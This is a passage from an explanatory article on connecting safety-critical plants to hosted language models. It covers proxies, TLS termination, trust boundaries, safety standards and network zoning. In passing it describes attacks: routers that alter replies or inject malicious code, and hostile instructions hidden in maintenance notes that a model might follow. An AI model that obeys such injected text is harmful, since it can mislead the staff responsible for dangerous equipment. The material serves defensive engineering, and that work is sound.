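# Calling an outside language model from a safety-critical system: trust boundaries, credentials and network zones

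## How a safety system calls an outside model, and who can read or change the exchange

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the controls of a chemical plant or a hospital's patient monitors. Much of the work around such a system is reading and writing text, which language models do well. Many of the strongest models run only on the machines of the companies that sell access to them, so an organisation that wants to use one must send its text over a network and wait for a reply. Such a model is called a hosted model, and the company that runs it is the provider. The operator is the organisation that runs the safety-critical system and answers for it.

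The operator's applications usually don't need to contact the provider directly. They can send requests through a proxy, also called a gateway, which is a server the operator runs to forward them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for having one: it provides a single address for several providers, hides the providers' keys behind an internal key, and keeps quotas and billing in one place. Outside companies sell the same service, and their proxies are called third-party routers. Most of the security research concerns routers whose owners may be dishonest. Its findings about what a router *can* do also apply to the operator's own proxy, which occupies the same position between application and provider, but its findings about how often routers misbehave do not, because the proxy has a different owner.

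In an invented example, a chemical plant has an alarm-advice service. When an alarm sounds, the service sends the alarm text and recent maintenance notes to a hosted model, which returns a likely cause and a suggested action for the control-room screen. One night the alarm is "high pressure, reactor 2", and the notes record that a fitter replaced the pressure sensor the day before. The model returns a misreading by the new sensor as the likely cause and suggests comparing the sensor with the gauge on the vessel. The plant also has a trip that closes the reactor's feed valve when the pressure passes a limit. The trip runs in its own controller and never calls the model. It is a safety function, an action that a system must perform to keep people from harm. The advice still matters because it may affect what the control-room staff do in the minutes before the trip acts.

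Other settings have the same parts in the same order. A hospital might send the text of clinical alerts to a hosted model for sorting, or a software company's internal monitor might send another program's activity log to a hosted model to check for anything that looks wrong.

### The path of one request

1. The alarm-advice application sits in the plant's private zone, a group of internal systems with the same security needs. It opens an encrypted connection to the proxy and sends the name of the model it wants, its standing instructions, the alarm text, the notes and some settings. It also presents an internal key, a credential that the proxy issued to it. In LiteLLM, an open-source proxy, these are "virtual keys", and an administrator creates them with a master key, as LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* explains.

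2. The proxy stands in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a network segment between the private network and the outside through which all traffic between them must pass. It ends the encrypted connection, which leaves the request as readable text in its memory. It then checks the key, and in the request flow that Mintlify hosts for one common proxy it also checks the application's budget and permissions. It logs the request too. The log may hold only sizes and times, or it may hold everything: Microsoft's *AI gateway in Azure API Management* includes an option to record full prompts and replies.

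3. The proxy picks a model deployment and puts the request into the form that the provider accepts. This can change the content. If a request contains a web link to a picture, say of a gauge, and the provider does not take links, LiteLLM downloads the picture and sends the image data instead.

4. The proxy drops the internal key and attaches the provider key, the secret that authorises requests to the provider and bills them to the operator. It opens a second encrypted connection, this time to the provider. Inside Microsoft's cloud the gateway can prove its identity through the platform and store no key at all, which is the method that Microsoft's *Configure AI Gateway in API Management for Azure AI Foundry* recommends.

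5. The provider's front end, the servers that receive customers' requests, ends the second connection, checks the provider key and hands the text to the machines that run the model. More may happen on the way. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, lists the components that can lie between a customer and a model, among them middleware that fills in default settings or inserts policy text, and separate processes that keep audit logs.

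6. The reply returns by the same path. The front end encrypts it for the proxy, and the proxy decrypts it, perhaps converts and logs it, and encrypts it again for the application.

A proxy can answer some requests from stored replies without calling the model. A sample LiteLLM configuration on Mintlify lets the proxy reuse replies for ten minutes, and it sends a request to one of Anthropic's models when OpenAI's fails. Both settings suit a chatbot, but at the plant, a second high-pressure alarm on reactor 2 might come eight minutes after the first and have a different cause. If the request carries no time stamp or fresh reading, its text is identical to the first and the proxy returns the old advice. Microsoft also offers "semantic" caching, which reuses a stored reply when a new prompt is similar to an old one. "High pressure, reactor 3" is very similar to "high pressure, reactor 2", so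 the cache might return advice for the wrong reactor, depending on how close a match the operator requires.

*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a design in which a proxy program called Envoy stops each exchange at four points (request headers, request body, response headers, response body) and passes the content to a routing service. The routing service returns either edits or a finished reply that replaces the model's. Client programs send ordinary requests "with no awareness of the routing layer". Microsoft likewise presents it as a convenience that applications need not know when the model service behind the gateway has changed. This is convenient for developers, but it creates a difficulty for whoever has to vouch for the plant's advice service, because the application gets no signal when something behind the proxy changes.

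### Who can read and alter what

The table follows the request outward from the plant.

| Hop | What it can read | What it can alter | A failure the application could not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Alarm text, notes, internal key, the reply as delivered | The request before it leaves; the way the advice appears on screen | A false maintenance note that somebody entered upstream |
| Proxy | The whole exchange in both directions, the internal key and the provider key | Instructions, alarm text, choice of model, settings, the reply | An edited action, a stored reply to an earlier alarm, a different model, a secret copy |
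| Network between proxy and provider | Addresses, server name, message sizes, timing | Nothing inside the messages without detection; it can delay or drop them | An outsider who works out from the traffic when the plant has trouble |
| Provider's front end | The whole exchange and the provider key | Settings, added instructions, the version of the model, the reply | Hidden instructions, a changed model under the old name, retained text |
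| Model | The text that the front end passes on | The reply, which it composes | A wrong cause in fluent prose, or an answer that follows an instruction hidden in the notes |

The evidence for these rows is uneven. Xie and colleagues analyse the proxy closely. They find that a machine carrying traffic it cannot read can still see the lengths and timing of the request and reply, the pattern in which the reply streams back, and the server's name and address. They assume that the provider and the model are honest, so their results offer no assurance about the last two rows. The front-end entries are based on Guan's list of components and on the fact that a server holding readable text can change it.

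Some alterations are part of normal operation rather than attacks. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists format conversion, caching and customer-approved model substitution as examples. It adds that when several intermediaries handle a request, the final response may reveal a problem without showing which of them caused it. If the plant's engineers noticed strange advice, the application's record would show them only the request it sent and the reply it received, and the fault could lie at any hop between.

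Each handover from one row to the next crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The most obvious is the boundary with the provider, which is linked to the operator only by a contract and a network connection. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) argues that an intermediary adds another boundary. Even the operator's own proxy adds one to some extent. It belongs to the same organisation as the application, but it faces the internet, and an intruder who reached it would be positioned between the application and everything outside.

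A component usually checks who sent it data but not the data itself. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for later components accepting earlier outputs without checking them. At the plant, a contractor's note passes through the maintenance database, the application and the proxy to the model, whose output appears as advice on a control-room screen. The proxy has verified the application's key and the provider has verified the proxy's, but nobody has verified the note. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher who ran text-only tests on a handful of models over three weeks in 2025, so the concept is more useful here than the measured rates.

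### Why two encrypted connections are not end-to-end encryption

Both connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects ordinary web browsing. Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, an IETF internet standard dated May 2026, specifies the current version, TLS 1.3. Even if an attacker completely controls the network, TLS lets the client confirm that it has reached the right server, allows only the endpoints to see the data, and prevents anyone from modifying the data in transit without detection. The length of the data stays visible unless the endpoints pad it. The standard defines an endpoint as the client or server of a single connection.

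The plant uses two TLS connections, one between the application and the proxy and another between the proxy and the provider's front end. The application checks the proxy's certificate but never receives the provider's, and it shares no encryption key with the provider. Even when TLS works correctly on both connections, the application cannot verify that the advice on the screen matches what the provider sent. The point where an encrypted connection ends and its contents become readable is called TLS termination, and it occurs here at both the proxy and the provider's front end.

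The operator could avoid a readable copy at the proxy by having the proxy pass encrypted packets through unopened. But the proxy could then no longer exchange the internal key for the provider key, inspect the text or log it, and the application would have to hold the provider key itself. That would remove most of the reasons for having a proxy. The proxy needs a readable copy to do this work, so Xie and colleagues treat the copy as the intended behaviour of such a server. They also point out that a client cannot tell from outside whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found nine of 428 third-party routers injecting malicious code, and reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

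Two research designs would narrow this gap. In one, Guan's AEX, the provider signs its answers. The provider's server computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any of the content changes) of the request as the client sent it and another of the complete reply, then signs the two together. The application recomputes both hashes and compares them with the signed ones. If someone at the proxy had changed "compare with the gauge on the vessel" to "silence the alarm", the hashes would not match. If the operator wants the proxy to edit a request, the proxy attaches a signed receipt for the edit. The proxy can still read everything, and AEX helps the plant only if the provider adopts it. So far Guan has a prototype and local tests.

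AEGIS, a design by Xie and colleagues, requires no changes by the provider. It moves TLS termination into an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot read. The application's side sends text only if an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program is running in the enclave, shows the expected program. In their tests, this added about six milliseconds per request. The enclave then opens an ordinary TLS connection to the provider, so the exchange still exists as readable text inside the enclave, where far fewer people and programs could get at it.

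### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Calling a connection to a model "secure" can mean any of four things. Confidentiality means only the intended parties can read the exchange. Integrity of the transported bytes means each party receives exactly what the other sent. Identity of the model means the model that answered is the one the operator asked for. Correctness means the answer is true, so in the example the new sensor is in fact misreading.

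Confidentiality and integrity can easily fail separately. If an employee copies the proxy's log, which holds every prompt in full, confidentiality has failed but the advice on the screen is unaffected. Wu and colleagues note that a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers, so good answers are not evidence of privacy. If an intruder on the proxy changes the suggested action but leaves the explanation as it was, integrity has failed. This failure is dangerous because the staff would read sound reasoning followed by a bad instruction. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* describes the same attack on commands that a coding assistant is about to run.

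A response can arrive with every byte intact and still come from a different model than expected, for instance when the provider puts a new version behind an old name. Cryptography on the path does not help much with this. AEGIS protects the bytes in transit, but the untrusted host still chooses the upstream account, and Xie and colleagues say they do not guarantee the routing as a whole. Guan says that a valid AEX signature does not prove that the provider used a particular set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), that no hidden prompt exists or that the output is true.

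The model's answer can be wrong even when everything else has worked and no log or certificate shows a fault. For example, the intended model might receive the genuine alarm and note but attribute the alarm to the new sensor, when a cooling valve has stuck and the pressure really is rising.

A network design determines where the proxy sits, which machines may connect to which, and where encryption begins and ends. These choices can partly protect confidentiality and integrity by shutting out everyone who merely carries the traffic and by reducing the number of machines that hold readable text. In an ordinary hosted service, they cannot keep the text from the provider, because its model has to read it. They can do very little to establish the model's identity. A valid certificate shows that the proxy has reached the provider's front end, but not which model is behind it, though an operator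 who avoids third-party routers at least removes one party who could swap the model. A network design cannot make the model's answers correct, but it can limit where a wrong answer can go, for example by leaving no route from the advice service to the controllers that move the valves.

There are three competing views on how an operator should handle these risks. One is to keep the outside model out of safety decisions. Another is to connect it only through separate network zones and a controlled proxy. The third is to assume that any answer may be wrong, late or missing, and to limit the actions it can trigger. The three approaches differ on whether a proxy reduces the risk or concentrates it in one machine, and on which credentials the connection needs and what a thief could do with one. They also differ on what can still cross a network boundary that the operator believes is closed, and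 on whether calling a model by name guarantees anything about how it will behave.

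## The case for keeping outside models out of safety decisions

The strictest of the three views is that a hosted model should have no part in any decision that people's safety depends on, however well the operator secures the connection. Its supporters can accept that the proxy, keys and network zones all work as intended and still object to the model itself, because the operator can neither inspect it nor stop the provider from changing it. Nobody at the plant can therefore show in advance how often it will be wrong.

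### The guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* supports this view. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

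The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because a model can invent a plausible falsehood and mislead the people who have to act. Any language model can do this, wherever it runs. The document also recommends that operators avoid sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models, remember that foreign companies answer to foreign governments, and ask vendors whether a product can run on the premises or without a constant link to the vendor's cloud. Running the model in-house would satisfy most of these recommendations about outside companies, but it would not address the main objection to using a model for safety decisions.

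To show where AI is used, the agencies rely on the Purdue model, a common way of sorting industrial systems by their distance from the physical process:

- Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, such as the pressure sensor and the feed valve on reactor 2.
- Level 1 holds the local controllers that act automatically. The controller that runs the plant's trip belongs here.
- Level 2 supervises a single process or line, and includes the screens that control-room staff watch.
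- Level 3 supervises the whole site. One example is the historian, a database of past readings.
- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the OT network. This is common practice and not a rule, but the alarm-advice service doesn't fit it well, because it takes alarm text from level 2, sends it outside the company, and puts the reply back on a level 2 screen. However, the agencies' examples for level 3 include AI recommendations that support staff decisions, so they don't rule out advice. The reader has to work out where a recommendation ends and a safety decision begins.

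The guidance is voluntary and overrides no existing law. Its version history lists only the initial version, and ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, a news article published after 29 September 2026, refers to the December 2025 document without mentioning a revision. Five of the same agencies have since issued joint guidance on the cost and supply of AI services. It advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready in case AI becomes unavailable, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*.

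### What a safety function has to prove

The longer argument for the agencies' one-sentence conclusion comes from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The basic international standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 came out before companies sold access to today's language models, so they don't address hosted models directly, but they set requirements that any component of a safety function has to meet.

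Suppose somebody proposes that the hosted model, rather than the trip, should decide when to close the feed valve on reactor 2.

Engineers must specify a safety function in writing, including what triggers it, what it does, how fast it does it and which state counts as safe. For a pressure trip, the specification might be "if the pressure exceeds 12 bar, close the feed valve within two seconds". A tester can check every part of that, but would have nothing to measure against if it said "close the valve if the situation looks dangerous". CISA and its partners add that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different replies. An operator can often reduce the randomness, but still won't know how the model will respond to an alarm worded in a way that nobody has tried.

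The operator must know which version of every program and device is in use, and must assess any change before making it. The provider of a hosted model can change it without giving the operator a chance to assess the change. Even if a contract promises notice of changes, the operator can't keep a model that the provider has decided to retire.

IEC 61508 gives operators three ways to justify using software they did not write. They can show that its developers followed the standard, that it has a documented record of use, or that a later assessment makes up for a development process that did not comply.

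- Compliance with the standard is out of reach, because a language model's behaviour comes from training on a huge body of text and not from a specification that somebody implemented and checked.
- A record of use has to concern the same version under similar conditions. Providers replace their models within months, and millions of office conversations reveal little about reactor alarms.
- An assessment after the fact needs design documents and test records in a detail that providers rarely release.

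A **safety integrity level (SIL)** is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable the function must be. For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, each grade is a band for the average probability that the function fails when called on. The last column below, which is a calculation and not part of the standard, gives the number of tests, all passed, that would support the upper limit of the band with 95% confidence. A function that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% with *p* at the upper limit gives the number of tests.

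| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Fails fewer than | Tests passed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 time in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that the test alarms resemble real emergencies and that the model doesn't change after testing. A plant could run 3,000 test alarms through a hosted model in an afternoon for little money, but it has few records of real emergencies to build them from, and it doesn't control the model. IEC 61508 also doesn't let engineers establish a program's integrity by its pass rate alone. The bands apply to the function as a whole and are mostly used to calculate random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development and checking methods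 that become stricter as the level rises. A hosted model would have to meet those requirements too, and any time the provider can't be reached would count against it.

An outside model may also respond too slowly. A safety trip often has to act within seconds, and CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology.

None of this stops an engineer from using a language model to help design a safety function. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, did so for a robot that works next to people. Their model read a machine-safety standard and helped to extract a rule, which requires that the distance between person and robot stay at or above

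*v*ₘₐₓ · *T*ₛₜₒₚ + *d*ₒffₛₑₜ

where *v*ₘₐₓ is the highest speed at which the two can approach each other, *T*ₛₜₒₚ is the delay before the stop signal goes out, and *d*ₒffₛₑₜ is a margin, for example one and a half times the braking distance. With an approach speed of 2 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres, the robot must stop if anyone comes within half a metre. An engineer can check that formula, and once it is installed the language model has no further role. The robot's cameras still depend on a neural network to detect people, so the rule is only as good as the distance it receives. The system is a prototype, and Huang and colleagues present it as a path toward the required performance level, without claiming certification.

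### Standards and law on AI in safety functions

Standards bodies have begun to write rules for AI in safety-critical systems, but none has yet given operators a way to certify a hosted model. The main document is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The robot rule is an example of AI as a design tool. A model that closed the feed valve would be AI inside a safety function, which proponents of this view reject.

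TR 5469 sets no requirements, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024*, a guide from the testing company Nemko Digital. Requirements are due in the report's successor, TS 22440, which will have three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as covering the same three arrangements and meant for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. That part was still a project in May 2026. The second part will contain guidance and the third examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part on 11 April 2026. Even after all three parts are published, operators will still have to meet IEC 61508 or IEC 61511.

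The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "safety component" as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The second part of the definition could cover a service that only gives advice. But a safety component counts as high-risk, and so is subject to the Act's heavier duties, only in certain settings. These include the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They also include products, such as some pressure equipment, for which EU law already requires an outside assessment. Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, so an alarm-advice service at a waterworks could be high-risk while an identical one at a chemical plant is not, unless it forms part of a regulated product.

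These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay gives operators time, but an operator who puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use can still become legally responsible for the whole system. It would then have to document the system's accuracy and risks without being able to examine the model.

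### Running the model on site

The usual alternative is to run an open-weights model, which anyone can download, on the operator's own machines. University Hospital Bonn has done this. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a single server in the hospital's data centre with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors. It ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware.

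The software has three network zones. An entry zone accepts traffic only from the hospital's internal network. A middle zone holds the chat interface and the model, and has no route to any outside network. An optional exit zone allows a few named connections, such as the one to the staff directory for logins, and only to fixed private addresses. Automated tests check that attempts to reach the internet from inside fail, and a monitor shuts the software down if a forbidden route opens. During the pilot, the monitor recorded no forbidden route opening. The hospital's data protection and information security officers agreed to let the system process patient records with the names left in.

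In July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents, used the system for a week with ten ready-made prompts. They reported no critical errors, meaning mistakes that could harm a patient if left uncorrected, in six of the ten tasks. Translation was one of the six and received a median quality rating of 9.5 out of 10. The model did worst at writing a conclusion from a scan's findings. That task's quality rating was 6, and three of the 16 people who tried it reported at least one critical error. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when reworking a given text than when producing something new. This is plausible, but the pattern is less clear than they suggest, because two of the 18 people who used the model to correct and improve a report also saw critical errors. All these figures come from a survey taken afterwards, so they exclude any errors the radiologists missed.

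This is the most useful evidence for the plant on local hosting, and it is mixed. If the plant moved the model on site, it could copy the zones and tests almost unchanged, and no outside company would see the alarm text. But the model would still have to infer a likely cause from an alarm and some maintenance notes. That is much closer to writing a conclusion from findings, where the Bonn model did worst, than to translating a report.

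In the pilot, the median wait for the first word was about three seconds, and the text then arrived at roughly 25 tokens (short pieces of words) per second, so a 100-token reply would take about seven seconds. That is fine for advice on a screen but too slow for many trips. The load was light, with at most 40 requests an hour and two at once. A serious upset at a plant can set off dozens of alarms within minutes, so an operator would need to test separately for those conditions.

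Network isolation is a practical reason to host a model locally. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory, recommends running AI agents on computers with direct access to the instrument controls. These computers usually sit on an isolated private network, so the agents need a model they can reach from there, either through a service the institution provides or on the facility's own machines. An institution's service might still pass requests to an outside company, so an operator would have to ask where the model runs. The paper also doesn't treat a local model as safe. It calls any agent that controls instruments a "fallible operator" and recommends enforcing the physical limits in firmware or control software, whichever model is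 in use.

Local hosting helps with controlled configuration because the operator has the model file. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a proxy for local models that uses this advantage. Before starting a model, the proxy compares the file's size and hash with values the operator has recorded, and it does not start the model if either differs. It can then record which file ran, with which settings and under which version of the software. After bad advice about reactor 2, the plant's engineers could look up which model had produced it and load the same file again, which no customer of a hosted model can do.

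Fisa acknowledges that Caleta's records have limits. The program that runs the model also writes the record and does not sign it, so the record would not convince an outsider who suspected the plant of altering it. Somebody could also swap the file after it is checked but before it is loaded. By default the records leave out prompts and replies, which protects privacy but omits what an accident investigator would want most. CISA and its partners tell operators to log inputs and outputs. The evidence is also thin, because Fisa tested one very small model on one Windows computer and did not examine the quality of its answers, and the paper is a company preprint without peer review.

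A local model meets the configuration demands of functional safety well. It does somewhat better than an outside model on evidence, because the operator can test one fixed version for as long as necessary. It does no better on specification, because a model file with the right hash will still repeat its earlier wrong answer about the sensor.

The loss in capability seems modest at first, but it grows while the plant keeps the same model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months in 2026. If the plant starts with that lag, spends six months testing the model and then keeps it for two years so that the test results stay valid, the model will end up almost three years behind the best. The plant can accept that for summarising notes, but it is harder to accept for diagnosis, where a stronger model might have spotted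 the stuck valve. The largest open models also need a server like Bonn's, and a smaller one may lag by more.

### When a person acts on the advice

The argument so far is very strong against letting a model close a valve, but few engineers would propose that anyway. The alarm-advice service is a harder case because the model closes no valves and a trained person reads every reply.

CISA and its partners treat human involvement as a safeguard and write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They say that keeping a person in the loop improves safety and reliability, among other benefits, but cite no measurements of how well people catch a model's mistakes. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may miss what the AI misses and may lose the skill to run equipment without it.

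Whether the advice is a safety decision depends on what the plant assumes its staff will do. Engineers who analyse process risks often count the staff's response to an alarm as a layer of protection, and commonly assume it stops nine dangerous events out of ten. Suppose the pressure in reactor 2 starts to climb dangerously once a year. If the staff stop nine of every ten such events, the trip has to act once in ten years. A trip in the SIL 2 band might fail five times in a thousand, so both layers would fail together about once in 2,000 years. Now suppose convincing but wrong advice leads the staff to miss one more event in every ten. The trip then has to act once in five years, and an accident is expected about once in 1,000 years. The risk has doubled, even though the trip still meets its SIL and has no connection to the model.

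By the same arithmetic, the risk would halve if good advice helped the staff stop 19 events in 20, and a plant that refused the service would give up that gain in safety. A supporter of the strict view has to reply that nobody yet knows whether the advice would raise or lower the risk at a given plant, and that an operator shouldn't find out during real emergencies. That reply is reasonable for now, but it would be much weaker if a plant ran the service in a simulator, with some of the advice deliberately wrong, and measured how its staff responded.

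The risk also depends on what the model advises. If it suggests "Compare the sensor with the gauge on the vessel", staff check an independent source, and the gauge will show if the model is wrong. If it suggests "The sensor is new and probably misreading, so no action is needed", staff who follow the advice lose the time in which a check would have helped. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to test AI output against other sensors and their own senses. This is sound, but the checking takes away some of the benefit of using a model. The radiologists at Bonn found that checking the model's suggested diagnostic codes saved little time over looking them up by hand.

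The most defensible form of this view therefore depends on what the plant's risk analysis assumes. If the analysis counts on a person's response, anything that shapes that response is part of the protection, and the operator should either keep a hosted model from influencing the response or stop counting on it. The plant could still use the model for shift summaries, maintenance planning and first drafts of procedures that engineers will review. It could not show the model's advice beside a live high-pressure alarm while its risk analysis still assumed that the staff would stop nine events in ten.

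## The case for connecting through separate network zones and a controlled proxy

A plant that satisfies the strict view, for example by no longer relying on its staff to respond to alarms, still has to decide how to connect the service. Supporters of the second view accept a hosted model for advice if the connection is narrow, logged and easy to cut off. They would treat the provider as plants already treat an outside contractor, who may be competent and honest but isn't allowed to plug a laptop into whichever socket they like. They want the network to keep a fault or an attack at the provider from reaching the machines that move the valves.

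Much of the case for separate zones and a controlled proxy comes from general guidance on industrial networks, and it rests more on engineering reasoning and practice than on measurement. A recent example is *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with seven partner agencies. It sets out goals, not minimum requirements. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Revision 3, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers firewalls and network layout in more detail. NIST began work on Revision 4 in January 2026, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on AI, cloud services and zero trust.

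### Dividing the plant into zones

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. Operators following it divide their equipment into zones and link the zones only through controlled connections called conduits. Part 3-2, from 2020, covers how to define the zones and assess the risk to each. Operators give each zone and conduit a target security level from 1 to 4, based on how capable an attacker it should withstand. These levels are unrelated to safety integrity levels, which are also numbered 1 to 4. Part 3-2 also has operators keep safety equipment in a separate zone from other control equipment, or treat the combined zone as safety-related.

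The example plant might end up with these zones:

- The safety zone holds the trip's controller and the sensor and valve that it uses.
- The control zone holds the other controllers, the alarm server and the usual control-room screens.
- The data zone holds a copy of the alarm record, the advice application, and a separate advice screen that stands on the control-room desk.
- The DMZ holds the proxy and a staging buffer, a storage area where maintenance notes wait for collection.
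- The management zone holds the log server and the administrators' workstation.

The maintenance database sits in the business network, and the provider is outside the company altogether.

*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) reports that many facilities forbid outbound connections from the computers that run their instruments, so software on those computers can't call a hosted model. The paper gives no figures, but the ban fits NIST's advice that firewalls should allow connections only between adjacent levels of the Purdue model. Running the advice application in the control zone, next to the alarms, would be simpler, but running it in the data zone lets the plant keep the ban and still use a hosted model. NCSC would put the copy of the plant's records in the DMZ, where business systems can query it. The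 example plant keeps its copy one zone further in, because the DMZ faces the internet and an intruder would learn a lot about the site from a full alarm record.

### The permitted connections

The firewalls between the zones start by denying everything, and the plant's engineers then add the few connections that the service needs.

| Source | Destination | Direction | Protocol | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
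| Alarm server, control zone | Alarm copy, data zone | One way, enforced by hardware | UDP (sending without acknowledgement) | Copy alarms and a few readings |
| Maintenance database, business network | Staging buffer, DMZ | Into the DMZ; a receipt returns | HTTPS (web traffic inside TLS) | Deliver recent notes |
| Advice application, data zone | Staging buffer, DMZ | Opened outward; notes return | HTTPS | Collect the notes |
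| Advice application, data zone | Proxy, DMZ | Opened outward; the reply returns | HTTPS | Ask for advice |
| Proxy, DMZ | Provider's front end | Opened outward; the reply returns | HTTPS | Forward the request |
| Proxy, DMZ | Company name server, business network | Opened by the proxy; an address returns | DNS (name lookup) | Find the provider's address |
| Application, proxy and firewalls | Log server, management zone | Opened by the sender; receipts return | Syslog (log records) over TLS | Keep records |
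| Administrators' workstation, management zone | Proxy, DMZ | Open only during approved work | SSH (remote administration) | Change settings |
| Anything else | Anything else | None | None | Deny and log |

The table has no row for the trip, so the advice service has no permitted route to it. No row permits another zone to open a connection into the control zone or the data zone. This follows NCSC's advice that every connection should start from inside the OT network, so that its perimeter has no ports open to outside connections.

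That advice doesn't cover malware already inside the network, which would also open its connections outward. NIST notes that plants vary widely in how they treat outbound traffic and suggests making the outbound rules as strict as the inbound ones. Under the plant's rules, malware in the data zone could contact nothing outside the zone except the proxy, the staging buffer and the log server.

The table also rules out some conveniences of common proxies. LiteLLM, for example, downloads linked pictures, but the firewall would block this because the proxy would have to contact whatever address was in the request. Switching to a second provider when the first fails would need another row in the table, and the plant would have to assess that provider too.

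### What the proxy checks

A firewall mostly controls which machines may connect. The proxy can read their requests, so it can also check what they send, but this access makes it a valuable target for attackers.

The simplest check is on the destination. The application names a model, and the proxy looks up the name in a list controlled by the plant's administrators, which here has one entry. The proxy ignores any address in the request. The firewall limits the destination separately, so a mistake in the proxy's settings doesn't open the whole internet. The firewall rule can be hard to keep correct because large providers change their IP addresses. If an engineer avoids the updates by allowing a cloud company's entire address range, the proxy can reach servers rented by any of that company's customers.

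The second check is on the fields in the request. NCSC recommends checking data at trust boundaries against a schema (a written description of the permitted fields and values) and rejecting anything that doesn't fit. The plant's schema might allow an alarm code, an equipment type, a reading, a time and up to 2,000 characters of maintenance notes. The proxy would refuse a request with any other field, and would delete the site's name, the fitter's name and the work-order number from the notes where it can recognise them. NCSC also says a check should decode any encoded content and examine the result, since encoded text could otherwise pass just by being within the length limit.

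CISA and its partners offer some guidance on what to remove. They give priority to protecting engineering data such as network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams, which stay useful to an attacker for a long time, and warn that short-lived measurements, such as pressures and flow rates, can reveal what a site is doing. The advice service needs none of the diagrams and only a few of the measurements. But removing too much can make the advice less useful. If the proxy strips out the make of the new pressure sensor, for example, the model's advice can't cover a fault that is common in that make.

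Work by dos Reis and Dravid gives some support for doing this in ordinary software rather than through instructions to the model. They built a server that checks a language model's requests to an electron microscope and refuses unknown fields and impossible values, such as a tilt of 95 degrees where the limit is 80. All 120 tests of the ordinary software passed in every run, while between 12 and 15 of the 15 tests involving a language model passed, depending on the run. They used a simulated microscope, and they call the result "bounded execution", not safety. The plant's case is harder in one respect, because its maintenance notes are free text. A schema can limit a note's length but can't tell whether the note is true or harmless, so hostile text can still get through.

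Limits on the rate and size of requests need to be calculated. Suppose the plant asks for advice on 200 alarms a day and each request takes up to 4 kilobytes, for a total of up to 0.8 megabytes a day. A limit of ten requests a minute at 8 kilobytes each would let an intruder who controlled the application send out about 115 megabytes a day. Adding a daily cap of 2 megabytes would cut that by more than 98% without affecting normal use. In a serious upset, however, a limit of ten requests a minute could block requests for advice just when the staff are busiest. The application could group related alarms into one request, but the plant should test this before relying on it.

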